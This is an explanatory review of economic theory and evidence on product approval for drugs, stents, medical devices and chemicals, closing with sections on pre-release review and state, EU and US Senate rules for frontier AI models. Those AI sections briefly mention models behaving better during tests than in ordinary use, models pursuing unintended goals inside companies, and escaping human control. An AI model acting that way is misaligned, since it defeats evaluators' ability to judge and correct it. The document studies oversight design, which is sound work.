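Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study harms that a developer could investigate before its product goes on sale. The developer divides a fixed amount of money and staff between finishing the product and looking for harm, so looking for harm makes it less likely to finish. Whatever it finds becomes public. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale. It may be able to ban a product without proof of harm, but it can fine the developer only when the harm is known, and the fine cannot exceed the developer's profit.

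They prove that any rules that lead the regulator to make the best decisions leave the developer with no reason to look for harm. When nobody knows how harmful a product is, the regulator should allow it if its expected harm is smaller than its total value. A developer that stays uninformed can then keep its whole profit, and looking for harm can only expose it to a fine or a ban.

If the expected harm is larger than the product's value, the regulator should ban the product unless someone shows that the harm is acceptable. In the model, however, the developer gains nothing by showing this, because fines take its entire profit from any product the regulator allows. The fines must be this large because the regulator cares about consumers and ignores the developer's profit, so it will not investigate enough unless consumers receive that profit through fines.

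This second case is less convincing than the first. Figueroa and colleagues count permit fees and compulsory safety spending as fines, but the rule would still take all the profit from a product that turned out to be almost harmless. A regulator that gave equal weight to profits and consumers would investigate properly without such fines, and the developer could again gain by looking for harm. The first case does not depend on the regulator's bias, because a developer gains by not looking as long as the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and penalises only known harm.

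The government can get developers to look by accepting worse decisions from the regulator. Figueroa and colleagues calculate the best compromise for a product worth 2 units, half of it profit and half a benefit to consumers:

| Expected harm | Ideal share of the developer's resources spent looking | Share under the best available rules | Ideal chance that the regulator's investigation finds the harm | Chance under the best available rules |
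|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 34% | 0% | 29% | 29% |
| 1.49 | 40% | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| 1.65 | 43% | 38% | 53% | 68% |
| 2.01 | 48% | 42% | 76% | 57% |
| 2.46 | 50% | 46% | 64% | 45% |

In the first two rows, getting the developer to look for harm would distort the regulator's decisions too much to be worthwhile. In the other rows, the regulator can ban products without proof, and fines are low enough that a developer keeps some profit if it shows its product is acceptable. In the last two rows, the low fines also lead the regulator to investigate less, which makes an unjustified ban more likely and gives the developer another reason to look. If the expected harm is less than the benefit to consumers, which is 1, no combination of these rules will get the developer to look.

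An approval requirement has the opposite problem, because a developer that earns nothing without evidence about the harm spends more on looking for it than is good for society. For example, if a developer's chance of finishing the product is proportional to the resources it spends on development, it will spend half its resources looking for harm and finish half as often as it would without looking.

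Competition can also discourage developers from looking for harm. In one of the paper's examples, a developer without competitors spends 47.5% of its resources looking for harm. When two developers compete and the one that invests more in its product nearly always wins, neither looks. When luck plays a larger part, each spends 31%, and the chance that at least one finds the harm is 52%, slightly higher than for the single developer.

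### Which assumptions cause the disagreements

Guerreiro and colleagues' 2023 model and the responsible-innovation model lead to opposite conclusions about liability because they make the developer liable under different conditions. In the 2023 model, the developer pays for harm even if nobody looked for it beforehand. In the responsible-innovation model, the developer pays only if someone establishes the harm, and its own search makes that more likely. The first assumption suits a factory explosion, which nobody can overlook, while the second suits a slight rise in a common disease, which may never be noticed unless somebody studies it.

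The models also differ on whether developers test too much or too little, depending on who bears the burden of testing. In the responsible-innovation model, looking for harm uses only the developer's own resources, and the developer does too little of it. In the 2026 model, a trial release exposes other people to the product, and the developer makes it too large. A regulator could therefore require more laboratory testing while limiting the number of people in a trial release. The excessive testing that worries Henry and colleagues arises instead because developers can profit from approval of a bad product.

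The choice between liability and permission depends largely on why developers are more optimistic than regulators. In the 2026 model, their optimism is mistaken, so limiting their trials prevents harm. Most screening models assume instead that developers know more than the regulator, in which case the same limit would hold back sound products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works better when developers are much better informed, disagree little with the regulator and can pay for the harm they cause. But before a trial, a regulator may be unable to tell whether a confident developer is well informed or mistaken.

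## Comparing the theory with drugs, medical devices and chemicals

Governments have changed their approval rules often enough to allow some checks on the theory. If the theory is right, fewer developers should apply when evidence becomes more expensive to produce, and those with weaker products, smaller markets or less money should drop out first. The products that still reach the market should have more evidence behind them. It is harder to check whether those products also do less harm, and hardest to check whether the ones that no longer reach the market were sound.

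### American and European rules for stents

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. Between 2004 and 2013, a company that wanted to sell one in the United States had to show the FDA that it was safe and effective, which generally required a randomised trial costing tens of millions of dollars. In Europe, the company had to show only safety and basic performance, and it submitted its evidence to a private certification body it chose. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compare purchases at 372 American hospitals with those at 416 hospitals in five European countries. They argue that the two systems differ because of political history rather than demand for stents, so the comparison can isolate the effect of the rules.

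| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale in an average month | 11 | 39 |
| Stents on sale at any time, 2004–2013 | 21 | 109 |
| Share with a published trial before launch | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients, where there was a published trial | 1,313 | 280 |

Europe's looser rule let in more products, with less evidence behind them. Stents that eventually reached both Europe and the United States arrived in Europe an average of 10 months earlier. About four in five European stents never reached the United States, but these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

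Comparing Europe with the United States cannot show whether the looser rule did more harm. Both required similar safety data, and Europe kept no public database of recalls. Grennan and Town describe a dispute in which consultants found no difference in recalls for devices sold in both regions. The FDA responded with 12 devices that Europe had approved but it had not, four of which caused serious injuries or other significant problems. The consultants' comparison leaves out devices sold only in Europe, and the FDA's case studies cannot show how often such devices cause harm.

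European doctors valued the extra evidence. When a stent on sale in Europe was also going through an American trial, their use of it became steadier and rose over time. Neither happened with stents that were not in American trials. Grennan and Town conclude that doctors learned from the trials and practically nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked stents to patients' later health. Without better records, any scheme that approved stents early and relied on use to reveal problems would have failed. They estimate that the total benefit to patients and manufacturers could rise by as much as 18% if doctors could learn as much from records of ordinary use as they do from trials.

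Grennan and Town also estimate that Europe would have gained most by requiring 16 or 17 more months of trials, which is close to what the United States required. The gain is 4% to 6% of the total benefit, or 1% to 3% after allowing for what Europe learned from American trials at no cost. The best requirement depends heavily on the cost of trials. If trials cost twice the assumed $1.6 million a month, and developers that cannot cover the cost drop out, the best extra requirement falls from 16 months to 7. At five times the assumed cost, it falls to zero. In an LSE blog post, they advise caution in applying the results to other products.

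Once the results of a stent's European trial were out, its manufacturer seemed to know no more than doctors did about how well it would work. This finding conflicts with the premise of most screening models that developers know more about their products than others do. If manufacturers had no such advantage, American trials were useful because they informed buyers, and few manufacturers needed deterring from seeking approval for stents they knew were poor.

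*Regulating New Product Testing* (Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck, 2024) uses the stent figures to simulate different rules. Without a rule, developers still do some testing because good results help them sell, and this produces 63% of the benefit that an ideal planner could achieve. Requiring a minimum amount of testing, whatever the results, produces 93%, while approving only products with good enough results produces 78%. The results-based rule does worse because developers with the most promising products need the least testing to meet it, although their tests would be useful to the most patients. But the simulation assumes that developers have no private information, so it leaves out the results-based rule's ability to deter those who know their products are poor.

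Europe has since tightened its device rules, so it now offers evidence on the effects of stricter approval. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that the median time from application to certificate is now 19 to 22 months, and that manufacturers say in surveys that they are moving first launches elsewhere. Manufacturers have an interest in saying so, and the review finds that the evidence is weakest on how the rules have affected patients. The European Commission proposed a partial relaxation in December 2025, and binding time limits for each stage of certification will apply from February 2027.

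### Moving devices to a lower risk class

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A company generally needs clinical evidence for a high-risk device. For a medium-risk device, it usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for most low-risk devices it only has to register its factory. In one industry survey, the approval process cost about $75 million for a high-risk device and about $24 million for a medium-risk one. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device down a class, and *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares these types with similar ones that stayed in their class.

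When 12 device types moved from high to medium risk, patents and new device submissions rose by 140% or more relative to the comparison groups. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600% from a base of one company per device type every ten years, which is roughly one extra company per device type every 20 months. Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA review, compared with about 50% among the most experienced. The theory predicts this when C falls, because a high cost of approval excludes the companies least able to bear it.

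Moving devices from medium to low risk had smaller effects on innovation. Patents rose by about 62%, though this increase is not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. The prices of medical procedures using the devices fell by 32%. The estimated drop is somewhat smaller when human coders, rather than a language model, match devices to procedures.

After the first move, serious injuries and deaths did not change consistently, although the preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose. After the second move, when the FDA stopped reviewing most of the devices before sale, reported hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%.

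Rogers attributes the improvement to liability. In the 1990s, a manufacturer whose medium-risk device had passed FDA review could often use this as a defence in court. Manufacturers kept much of this protection when the FDA moved a device from high to medium risk, but lost it when the FDA moved a device to low risk. Larger companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, then filed more patents that mentioned safety. Among small companies, reports of serious injuries fell less, and the share of injury claims that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. This fits the prediction that liability makes developers more careful only if they can pay damages. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had no such legal protection to lose, safety did not change.

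The injury data may not be good enough to support this explanation. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, notes that the FDA's database took in reports from hospitals from 1991, from distributors and volunteers from 1993, and from manufacturers only from 1996. Many of the reclassifications to low risk happened around that time, so the earlier counts may be too low to show whether injuries in the two groups of devices were following the same trend beforehand. Rogers replies that the fall also appears in the 15 device types for which it was possible to adjust for how often doctors used them, and cites the absence of any change in 2015 as evidence against a reporting problem. But one would also expect no fall in 2015 if changes in reporting had produced the earlier one, because the database was well established by then.

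The FDA also chose to move devices with good safety records. Rogers finds that the results were better for older types of device, and estimates that a move from high to medium risk stops making safety worse once a type has been in use for about 30 years, and a move from medium to low risk after 63 years. These estimates come from straight lines fitted to a limited number of cases. They don't support relaxing the rules on new kinds of product whose failure modes are still unknown.

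### The cost of being first

*Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) examines FDA device approvals from 1977 to 2007 and finds that the first device in a new category spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the second. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs the pioneer 8% of its expected revenue over the product's life. Companies short of money were less likely to go first, and their share of pioneers was 25% to 52% lower than their share of later entrants.

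How new a technology was made little difference to how long the FDA took to review it. Review time seemed to depend more on whether the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how the application would be judged. Once it had, later approvals took about 40% less time. But agencies tend to publish guidance after they have learned how to assess a product, so some of the reduction may come from experience. Companies that choose to go first may also differ from those that wait.

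In the screening models, delay is a poor way to make approval costly because it mostly hurts developers of sound products. In the earlier example, a $10 million trial has a 5% false-pass rate and 80% power, and approval is worth $100 million. If a delay cuts the value of approval by 8%, the developer of a sound product loses $6.4 million on average, while the developer of an unsound product loses only $400,000, because the sound product is much more likely to be approved. An application fee would cost both the same, and clear guidance would remove the delay without making the test easier to pass.

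### New drugs after the 1962 law

In 1962, the United States began to require proof that new drugs were effective. The number of new drugs reaching the market each year then fell by more than half. Peltzman (1973) used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the cost of compliance. In Peltzman's calculation, patients lost far more from the absence of effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones, with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

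The comparison is of the United States before and after the law, so anything else that changed in those years could have caused the decline in new drugs. The FDA and others argued that researchers were running out of promising ideas. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, had also made companies and doctors more cautious. Supporters of Peltzman's conclusion replied that new drugs declined more sharply in the United States than in the rest of the world. This supports their case but does not show which part of the law was responsible, because the same law replaced notification with approval and gave the FDA more control over human trials.

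Critics also questioned how Peltzman valued the missing drugs. He mainly inferred a drug's worth from how much doctors kept prescribing it, which works only if doctors find out when a drug is useless. The stent data suggest that they may not, at least when nobody collects results systematically. Grennan and Town reach a much more favourable conclusion about strict testing than Peltzman did, though for a different product and period. The two results are compatible if early drug companies faced high costs for evidence that added little, but neither study measures the cost and value of evidence in the other's market.

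### Which drugs developers keep testing

Screening depends on developers acting on what they know, and researchers can use trial registries to check whether they do. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, collected 12,621 p-values from 4,977 drug trials on the US government's public registry. If companies were adjusting their analyses to get under the 5% significance threshold, p-values would cluster just below it. They find no such cluster, although earlier work had found one in academic journals.

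Trials that companies paid for show a suspicious difference between stages. In these trials, 46% of the main results were statistically significant in Phase II, the middle stage of testing, and 71% in Phase III. In trials run by universities and government agencies, the figure was 35% at both stages.

The innocent explanation is that companies drop drugs that do badly in Phase II. To measure this, Adda and colleagues matched 1,167 Phase II trials to any Phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They then calculated how many significant Phase III results to expect if companies continued only with the drugs they actually continued with:

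| | Ten largest companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from Phase II to Phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Part explained by dropping weak candidates | 18.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Part left unexplained | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

For the largest companies, the unexplained part is small enough to be due to chance. For the others it is not, and the number of their Phase III results also jumps at the significance threshold. Adda and colleagues think these companies may be leaving out some unsuccessful results. The method cannot prove this, because it assumes that a drug will on average do as well in Phase III as a similar one did in Phase II. Larger Phase III trials would make significant results more common than the method assumes, while drugs that did well in Phase II by luck would tend to do worse in Phase III.

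The smaller companies were also more willing to continue after a weak Phase II result. Under the model of risk-averse developers described earlier, they should be less willing, since a small company has more to fear from a failed trial. Adda and colleagues suggest that a large company gives up more readily because it has other projects to spend the money on. A company with a single drug may have nothing else to try. Small developers may therefore be the most likely to submit doubtful products to a regulator, even if they are also the most easily bankrupted by a strict rule.

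The Phase III figures allow a rough estimate of how many drugs at that stage are useless. If sound drugs had an 80% chance of a significant result and useless ones 5%, the overall rate of 71% would imply that about one result in eight came from a useless drug. If sound drugs had a 90% chance, the share would be nearly one in four. Any unreported failures would raise both estimates. The data don't distinguish developers that knew their drug was useless from those that were honestly wrong.

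### Follow-up trials under accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) counts 278 of these approvals up to 2021, and the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 up to June 2025.

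Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* counts each use of a drug separately and finds 344 accelerated approvals. The FDA converted 189 to full approval, 45 were withdrawn, and 110 were still open. A separate count, *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, covers 1992 to 2025 and excludes vaccines and gene therapies. It finds that 60% of approvals were confirmed, 14% were withdrawn and 26% were still open.

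Of the 234 resolved cases in the first count, about one in five ended in withdrawal. The final share could be between 13%, if every open case succeeds, and 45%, if none does. Withdrawal also doesn't always mean that a drug failed, because a company may give up a use for commercial reasons.

Full approval does not always mean that patients live longer or feel better, either. Tibau and colleagues studied 102 uses of cancer drugs that had moved from accelerated to full approval, and a member of the team says in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) that most confirmatory trials still measure a surrogate, often an unvalidated one. A drug can therefore gain both approvals by improving a surrogate that does not predict whether patients benefit.

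The theory predicts that a developer already selling its product will be slow to finish a test that could end those sales. RAPS's *Study*, a news report from a society of regulatory specialists, describes research in which more than half of confirmatory trials missed the agreed date, including 93% of those outside cancer. This does not prove that companies were stalling, because patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they might not receive a drug they could buy.

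According to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, FDA figures show that cancer drugs took an average of 3 years to convert from accelerated to full approval when the confirmatory trial was running at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years when it started later. The developer of a drug that earns $100 million a year would take in $190 million over those extra 1.9 years, whether or not the drug works. Companies may have started trials earlier for drugs they had more faith in, which would exaggerate the effect of an early start. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to require that the trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

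A regulator can also weaken accelerated approval by not using it. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a study of 385 cancer drug approvals between 2006 and 2025, in which approvals based on trials without a comparison group became more common. When a drug receives ordinary approval on such evidence, its developer may never have to run a trial to confirm its benefit.

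### Chemicals sold with and without test data

Chemicals differ most sharply from drugs in how much evidence the law demands. Under a 1976 US law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new substance. It had to hand over any safety data it already had but did not have to generate any. If the agency did not act within those 90 days, the company could begin production. The agency could require tests only if it showed that the substance might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it, which was difficult without tests.

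The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data, so the Environmental Protection Agency usually had to predict a substance's effects from those of similar molecules. Models of strategic ignorance would imply this shortage of data when a company can usually go ahead without testing.

The European Union adopted the opposite principle, "no data, no market", in a 2006 law known as REACH. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit data on it, and the required tests increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The cost of evidence therefore rises with the size of the market, so C/R falls less steeply than it would if every company ran the same tests. Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by the final deadline for those already in use, in 2018.

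Registration, however, lets a company sell a chemical without approval once its file is complete, and the European Chemicals Agency checks the quality of only some files. In 2018 it found important gaps in roughly three-quarters of the files it checked, though it had selected many of them because it suspected problems. The European Union later raised the minimum share of files to be checked from 5% to 20%. A regulator that requires developers to submit data needs a credible way to check it, or they will spend as little as they can on meeting the requirement.

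The United States changed its chemicals law in 2016. The Environmental Protection Agency must now reach a decision on each new substance before production starts, and it can order tests more easily, but companies still do not have to submit a fixed set of tests. The American figures describe notices for new substances, while the European figures mostly describe substances already on sale, so they are not a controlled comparison. They show how much paperwork each law produced, but not which law prevented more illness. Such illness may appear decades after exposure and have many other causes.

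The small number of American notices with test data also casts some doubt on the argument that customers will punish a seller that stays silent, because chemical buyers apparently did not demand tests often enough to make them routine. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number, and the first player earned more if the guess was high. If guessers were fully suspicious, only players with the lowest number would stay silent. But players also hid other low numbers, and guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. The players did not have to pay for their information and no regulator judged it, so the experiment tests whether customers are suspicious enough of silence, but not how an approval threshold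 affects disclosure.

### The products that never reached a regulator

The best-supported prediction is that expensive evidence keeps products off the market and that inexperienced or poorly funded companies drop out first. This prediction holds for stents and reclassified devices, and probably for drugs after 1962. There is also good evidence that developers use early results to decide what to submit, and that they produce less evidence when they can sell without it. The argument that liability can replace review rests mainly on the disputed injury reports.

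No study here tests the C/R rule itself. A test would require a regulator to change its threshold without changing the cost of testing, and researchers to know what developers privately believed about their products. In practice, the cost, the delay and the standard of proof tend to change together. For example, the FDA's recent move from two main trials to one changed both the cost of testing and the chance of passing by luck, so it will be hard to tell which caused any rise in weak applications.

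Most of the products that developers never submit cannot be observed, but two of the studies give evidence of some of them. Of the 109 stents on sale in Europe, 88 were never available to American patients. When the FDA moved devices from high to medium risk, submissions jumped at once, while patents rose only gradually. New research could not have produced devices that quickly. Rogers attributes part of the jump to products that companies either had developed but held back because approval cost too much, or were already selling in Europe.

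Neither study shows how many of the missing products were sound. Grennan and Town's model offers an estimate for stents. With 12 more months of required trials in Europe, 76 new stents would have entered the market over ten years if every developer had gone ahead regardless of cost, but only 32 if developers that could not expect to recover the cost had stayed out. The first stents excluded would have been worse than average, as a regulator would hope, but longer trial requirements would have started to exclude better ones. The model calculates these results from assumed trial costs rather than counting real decisions.

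All of these figures also cover only products that somebody had already made, so they miss projects that companies dropped early or never started. Patents rose gradually after reclassification, which suggests that such projects existed but doesn't show whether the devices would have helped or harmed their users.

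## Designing pre-deployment review for AI models

Suppose a developer cannot release a new AI model without a regulator's approval. The required tests cost $20 million, and the model would earn $5 billion in the year before a newer one replaces it. C/R is then 0.4%, so the cost of testing deters the developer from submitting a model it knows falls short of the standard only if such a model has less than a 0.4% chance of passing. For the $50 million drug trial with a $1 billion market, the limit was 5%.

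The $5 billion figure assumes that refusal is final. An AI developer can usually retrain a refused model and submit it again, so refusal may only delay the release. If the repairs take three months, the delay costs $1.25 billion. The developer then has to choose between repairing the model first and submitting it as it is, with the option of repairing it if the regulator refuses. A successful bluff now gains the developer $1.25 billion instead of $5 billion, so C/R rises to 1.6%, or about one in 62. In this case, a milder refusal makes bluffing less attractive. But this works only if the developer really has to repair the model, because letting the same model through after three months would only postpone the harm.

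A strict threshold costs less to meet in AI than in medicine. A test that passes 80% of sound models at a 5% threshold would pass only about 43% at a 0.4% threshold. Doubling the number of independent test questions, which is fairly cheap, would bring the figure back to 80%.

Cheap testing also weakens deterrence by making repeated attempts cheap. Suppose the first attempt costs $20 million, and producing and testing each slightly different version of the model costs another $100,000. If each version should fail but has an independent 0.4% chance of passing, 100 attempts cost about $30 million and have a 33% chance of at least one pass. If approval is worth $5 billion, that chance is worth $1.65 billion. The real chance would be lower because versions of the same model tend to fail in the same way, but the attempts would be profitable at any chance above 0.6%.

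### Making failure expensive

If testing costs too little to deter bluffing, the regulator can charge an application fee. In the version of the example where refusal sets the developer back three months, suppose an unsound model passes 5% of the time. Bluffing then gains the developer $42.5 million on average, so a fee of that size would remove the incentive. Developers of sound models would have to pay the fee too, but a deposit that they lose only if their model fails would cost them less. The deposit would have to be about $45 million, but a developer whose sound model passes 80% of the time would lose only $9 million on average.

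The regulator can also make a refused developer wait longer than the repairs take. At $5 billion a year, each day is worth about $13.7 million, so even a short wait is a heavy penalty:

| False-pass rate | Average gain from bluffing | Extra wait that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | none | none |
| 5% | $42.5 million | 3 days |
| 20% | $230 million | 3 weeks |
| 50% | $605 million | 3 months |
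| 74% | $905 million | 8 months |

A wait also works without the regulator knowing what the model is worth, because a more valuable model makes bluffing more tempting but also makes each day of waiting more expensive. At a 5% false-pass rate, an extra five-day wait would deter bluffing at any market value, even if the tests were free, as long as the model earned about the same each day and took three months to repair.

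A wait does not deter a developer whose model cannot be fixed, since that developer loses nothing by waiting. The regulator could also delay its review of the developer's later models if it caught the developer bluffing. Carpenter and Ezell describe a similar pressure on drug companies. These companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable one has good reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. AI developers also depend on a stream of new products.

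Penalties after release are another possibility, but they would have to be very large. If the whole $5 billion were at stake and the false-pass rate were 5%, the expected penalty would have to be $4.6 billion by the formula given earlier.

### Measuring, observing and enforcing

All of these deterrents work only if the regulator has a meaningful test and can enforce a refusal. Carpenter and Ezell examine what made this possible for drugs and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

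Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for, but an AI model can work in so many settings that nobody can list every possible harm, let alone assign probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, to the stress tests that regulators use on financial institutions. Both tend to cover disasters that people have already imagined. For example, stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Models may also learn to behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

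These gaps weaken deterrence more than an average false-pass rate suggests. Tests might catch nearly all dangerous models but miss one kind of danger. A developer that knows its model has that danger can then expect to pass almost every time, so neither a fee nor a wait will deter it. Even for harms that the tests do cover, a clean result can leave a large risk. By the rule of three, a test of 30,000 independent prompts with no harmful answers is still consistent with up to 100,000 harmful answers a day from a service that handles a billion prompts daily.

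The regulator must also decide what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule, but companies can change a model's behaviour after approval by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or by connecting it to other software. Requiring a new application for every change would give the regulator far too many to review, but requiring none would let a developer win approval for one model and sell something quite different. A service that sends questions to several models can also pass review even if each model would fail on its own, by the mixture theorem described earlier.

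AI development is also harder to observe. Drug trials are difficult to conceal, and banks are watched even more closely. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI developers have no comparable supervision and often prefer not to share information about their models. Even in medicine, formal duties are not enough without supervision. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of them.

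Refusal is also harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. Insurers and doctors help keep unapproved drugs off the market, and an unused rejected drug endangers few people. But someone could steal a rejected AI model, or a laboratory in another country could develop a similar one. The largest training runs are easier to detect because they need expensive data centres, whose owners could report them. Such reporting will become less useful if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

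Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI, though they consider enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and approval came later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators could likewise learn from reporting rules first. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, an accident might be severe enough to leave no opportunity to apply the lesson.

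### Risks that begin before release

A drug that would fail review harms few people if its developer never applies for approval, but an AI model that would fail can do harm without ever going on sale. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists three ways this can happen: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or the model, while being used inside the company, may pursue goals its developer did not intend. A review just before release comes too late to prevent any of these.

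In models of drug approval, deterring the developer of a failing product solves the problem. But an AI developer that expects refusal may keep the model for its own use, perhaps to write software or help develop the next model. A strict rule for release could therefore leave the most dangerous models running inside companies, where outsiders know least about them.

METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before a model is widely used internally, and predicting those abilities before training. It also wants better security and monitoring inside companies, because stopping a training run does not remove the risk that someone will steal the model. It still considers pre-release testing necessary.

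Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system that starts much earlier. Based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, it has five stages:

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The computing power it expects to use | Whether the model needs review |
| Before training | The design, predicted abilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may begin |
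| Training | Test results from unfinished versions of the model | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must show |
| Testing | Results of the agreed experiments | Whether, and in what settings, the developer may deploy the model |
| After deployment | Incident reports and further tests | Whether the model still meets its conditions |

The regulator asks developers to predict their model's abilities and gives them reasons to be accurate. If a developer overestimates the model's abilities, it has to pay for safety measures it does not need. If it underestimates them, the regulator may pause training when the model exceeds the prediction. These incentives help even when the developer has no secret knowledge of a danger, because they give it a reason to find out what its training methods will produce.

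Early decisions also reduce the sunk-cost problem described above, because a developer refused approval before training can still save the money it would have spent on training.

For the final tests, the regulator would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without saying in advance which ones, and could build its own private set of tests. This would make it harder for a developer to fake results or train a model to pass known questions. The regulator would also have full access to the model's internal workings. If the model did not meet a requirement, the developer could change it or accept a narrower use that the requirement did not cover, much as it would under a graded licence.

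The aviation comparison is weakest on the requirements. One US aircraft rule specifies how steeply a twin-engine plane must be able to climb after reaching 400 feet. No one has an equally precise rule for whether an AI model will escape human control. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this and suggests that early requirements may have to rely more on general principles. A regulator would then find it much harder to estimate how often a failing model would pass.

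Salvador's first stage could also miss dangerous models, because it would cover only those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no model had reached when the proposal appeared. A computing threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) outperformed one from two years earlier with 280 billion. The regulator would therefore need the power to review models below the threshold that have dangerous abilities, and Salvador allows some exceptions of this kind.

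Enforcement inside companies would still be difficult. A developer could secretly use an unapproved model, or deploy a different model from the one it submitted. *Certified Safe* recommends inspections and whistleblower protection, but a company's staff would usually learn of a breach long before an inspector did.

### Publishing duties and blocking powers

American states have mostly required AI developers to publish information while letting them decide whether to release a model. California's SB 53 is the leading example. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials ways to check their claims. It is meant to produce evidence for later laws. New York's RAISE Act, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. Illinois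 is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The European Union has gone further. The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that in August the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market.

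The US Congress has considered even stronger powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government stop a model's release. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the negotiations had stalled. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that three newer bills, the SAFE AI, FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

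Outside Congress, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026) is a model law from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In early December 2026, the main rules and proposals stood as follows:

| | Status | Testing and reporting | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
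| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days | No approval step |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No approval step |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits from 2028 | No approval step |
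| EU AI Act | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 | Developers assess serious risks, and the Commission can run its own evaluations | Commission can restrict market access |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September, with no published text | Negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests | Government could block a release, and the developer could go to court |
| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | A new regulator would set up evaluations | No release without approval |
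| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Compulsory risk assessments and outside testing | Government could block risky training |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Proposal | Independent tests before use or deployment | Ban on the most dangerous systems |

A developer that tests its own model can report the results selectively, so it matters who runs the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for compulsory independent audits, with evaluations before both internal use and release. They also wanted Congress to let states pass stricter laws, whereas the Senate draft would have overridden state rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Outside auditors make it harder to hide results, but their audits can block a failing model only if someone acts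 on the findings.

The standard a model must meet matters as much as who tests it. Under SB 53, developers largely write their own safety frameworks, so a company can reduce its risk of failing by promising less. The Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. Courts can apply such a duty after an accident, but it doesn't set a pass mark that a regulator could use to calculate a false-pass rate.

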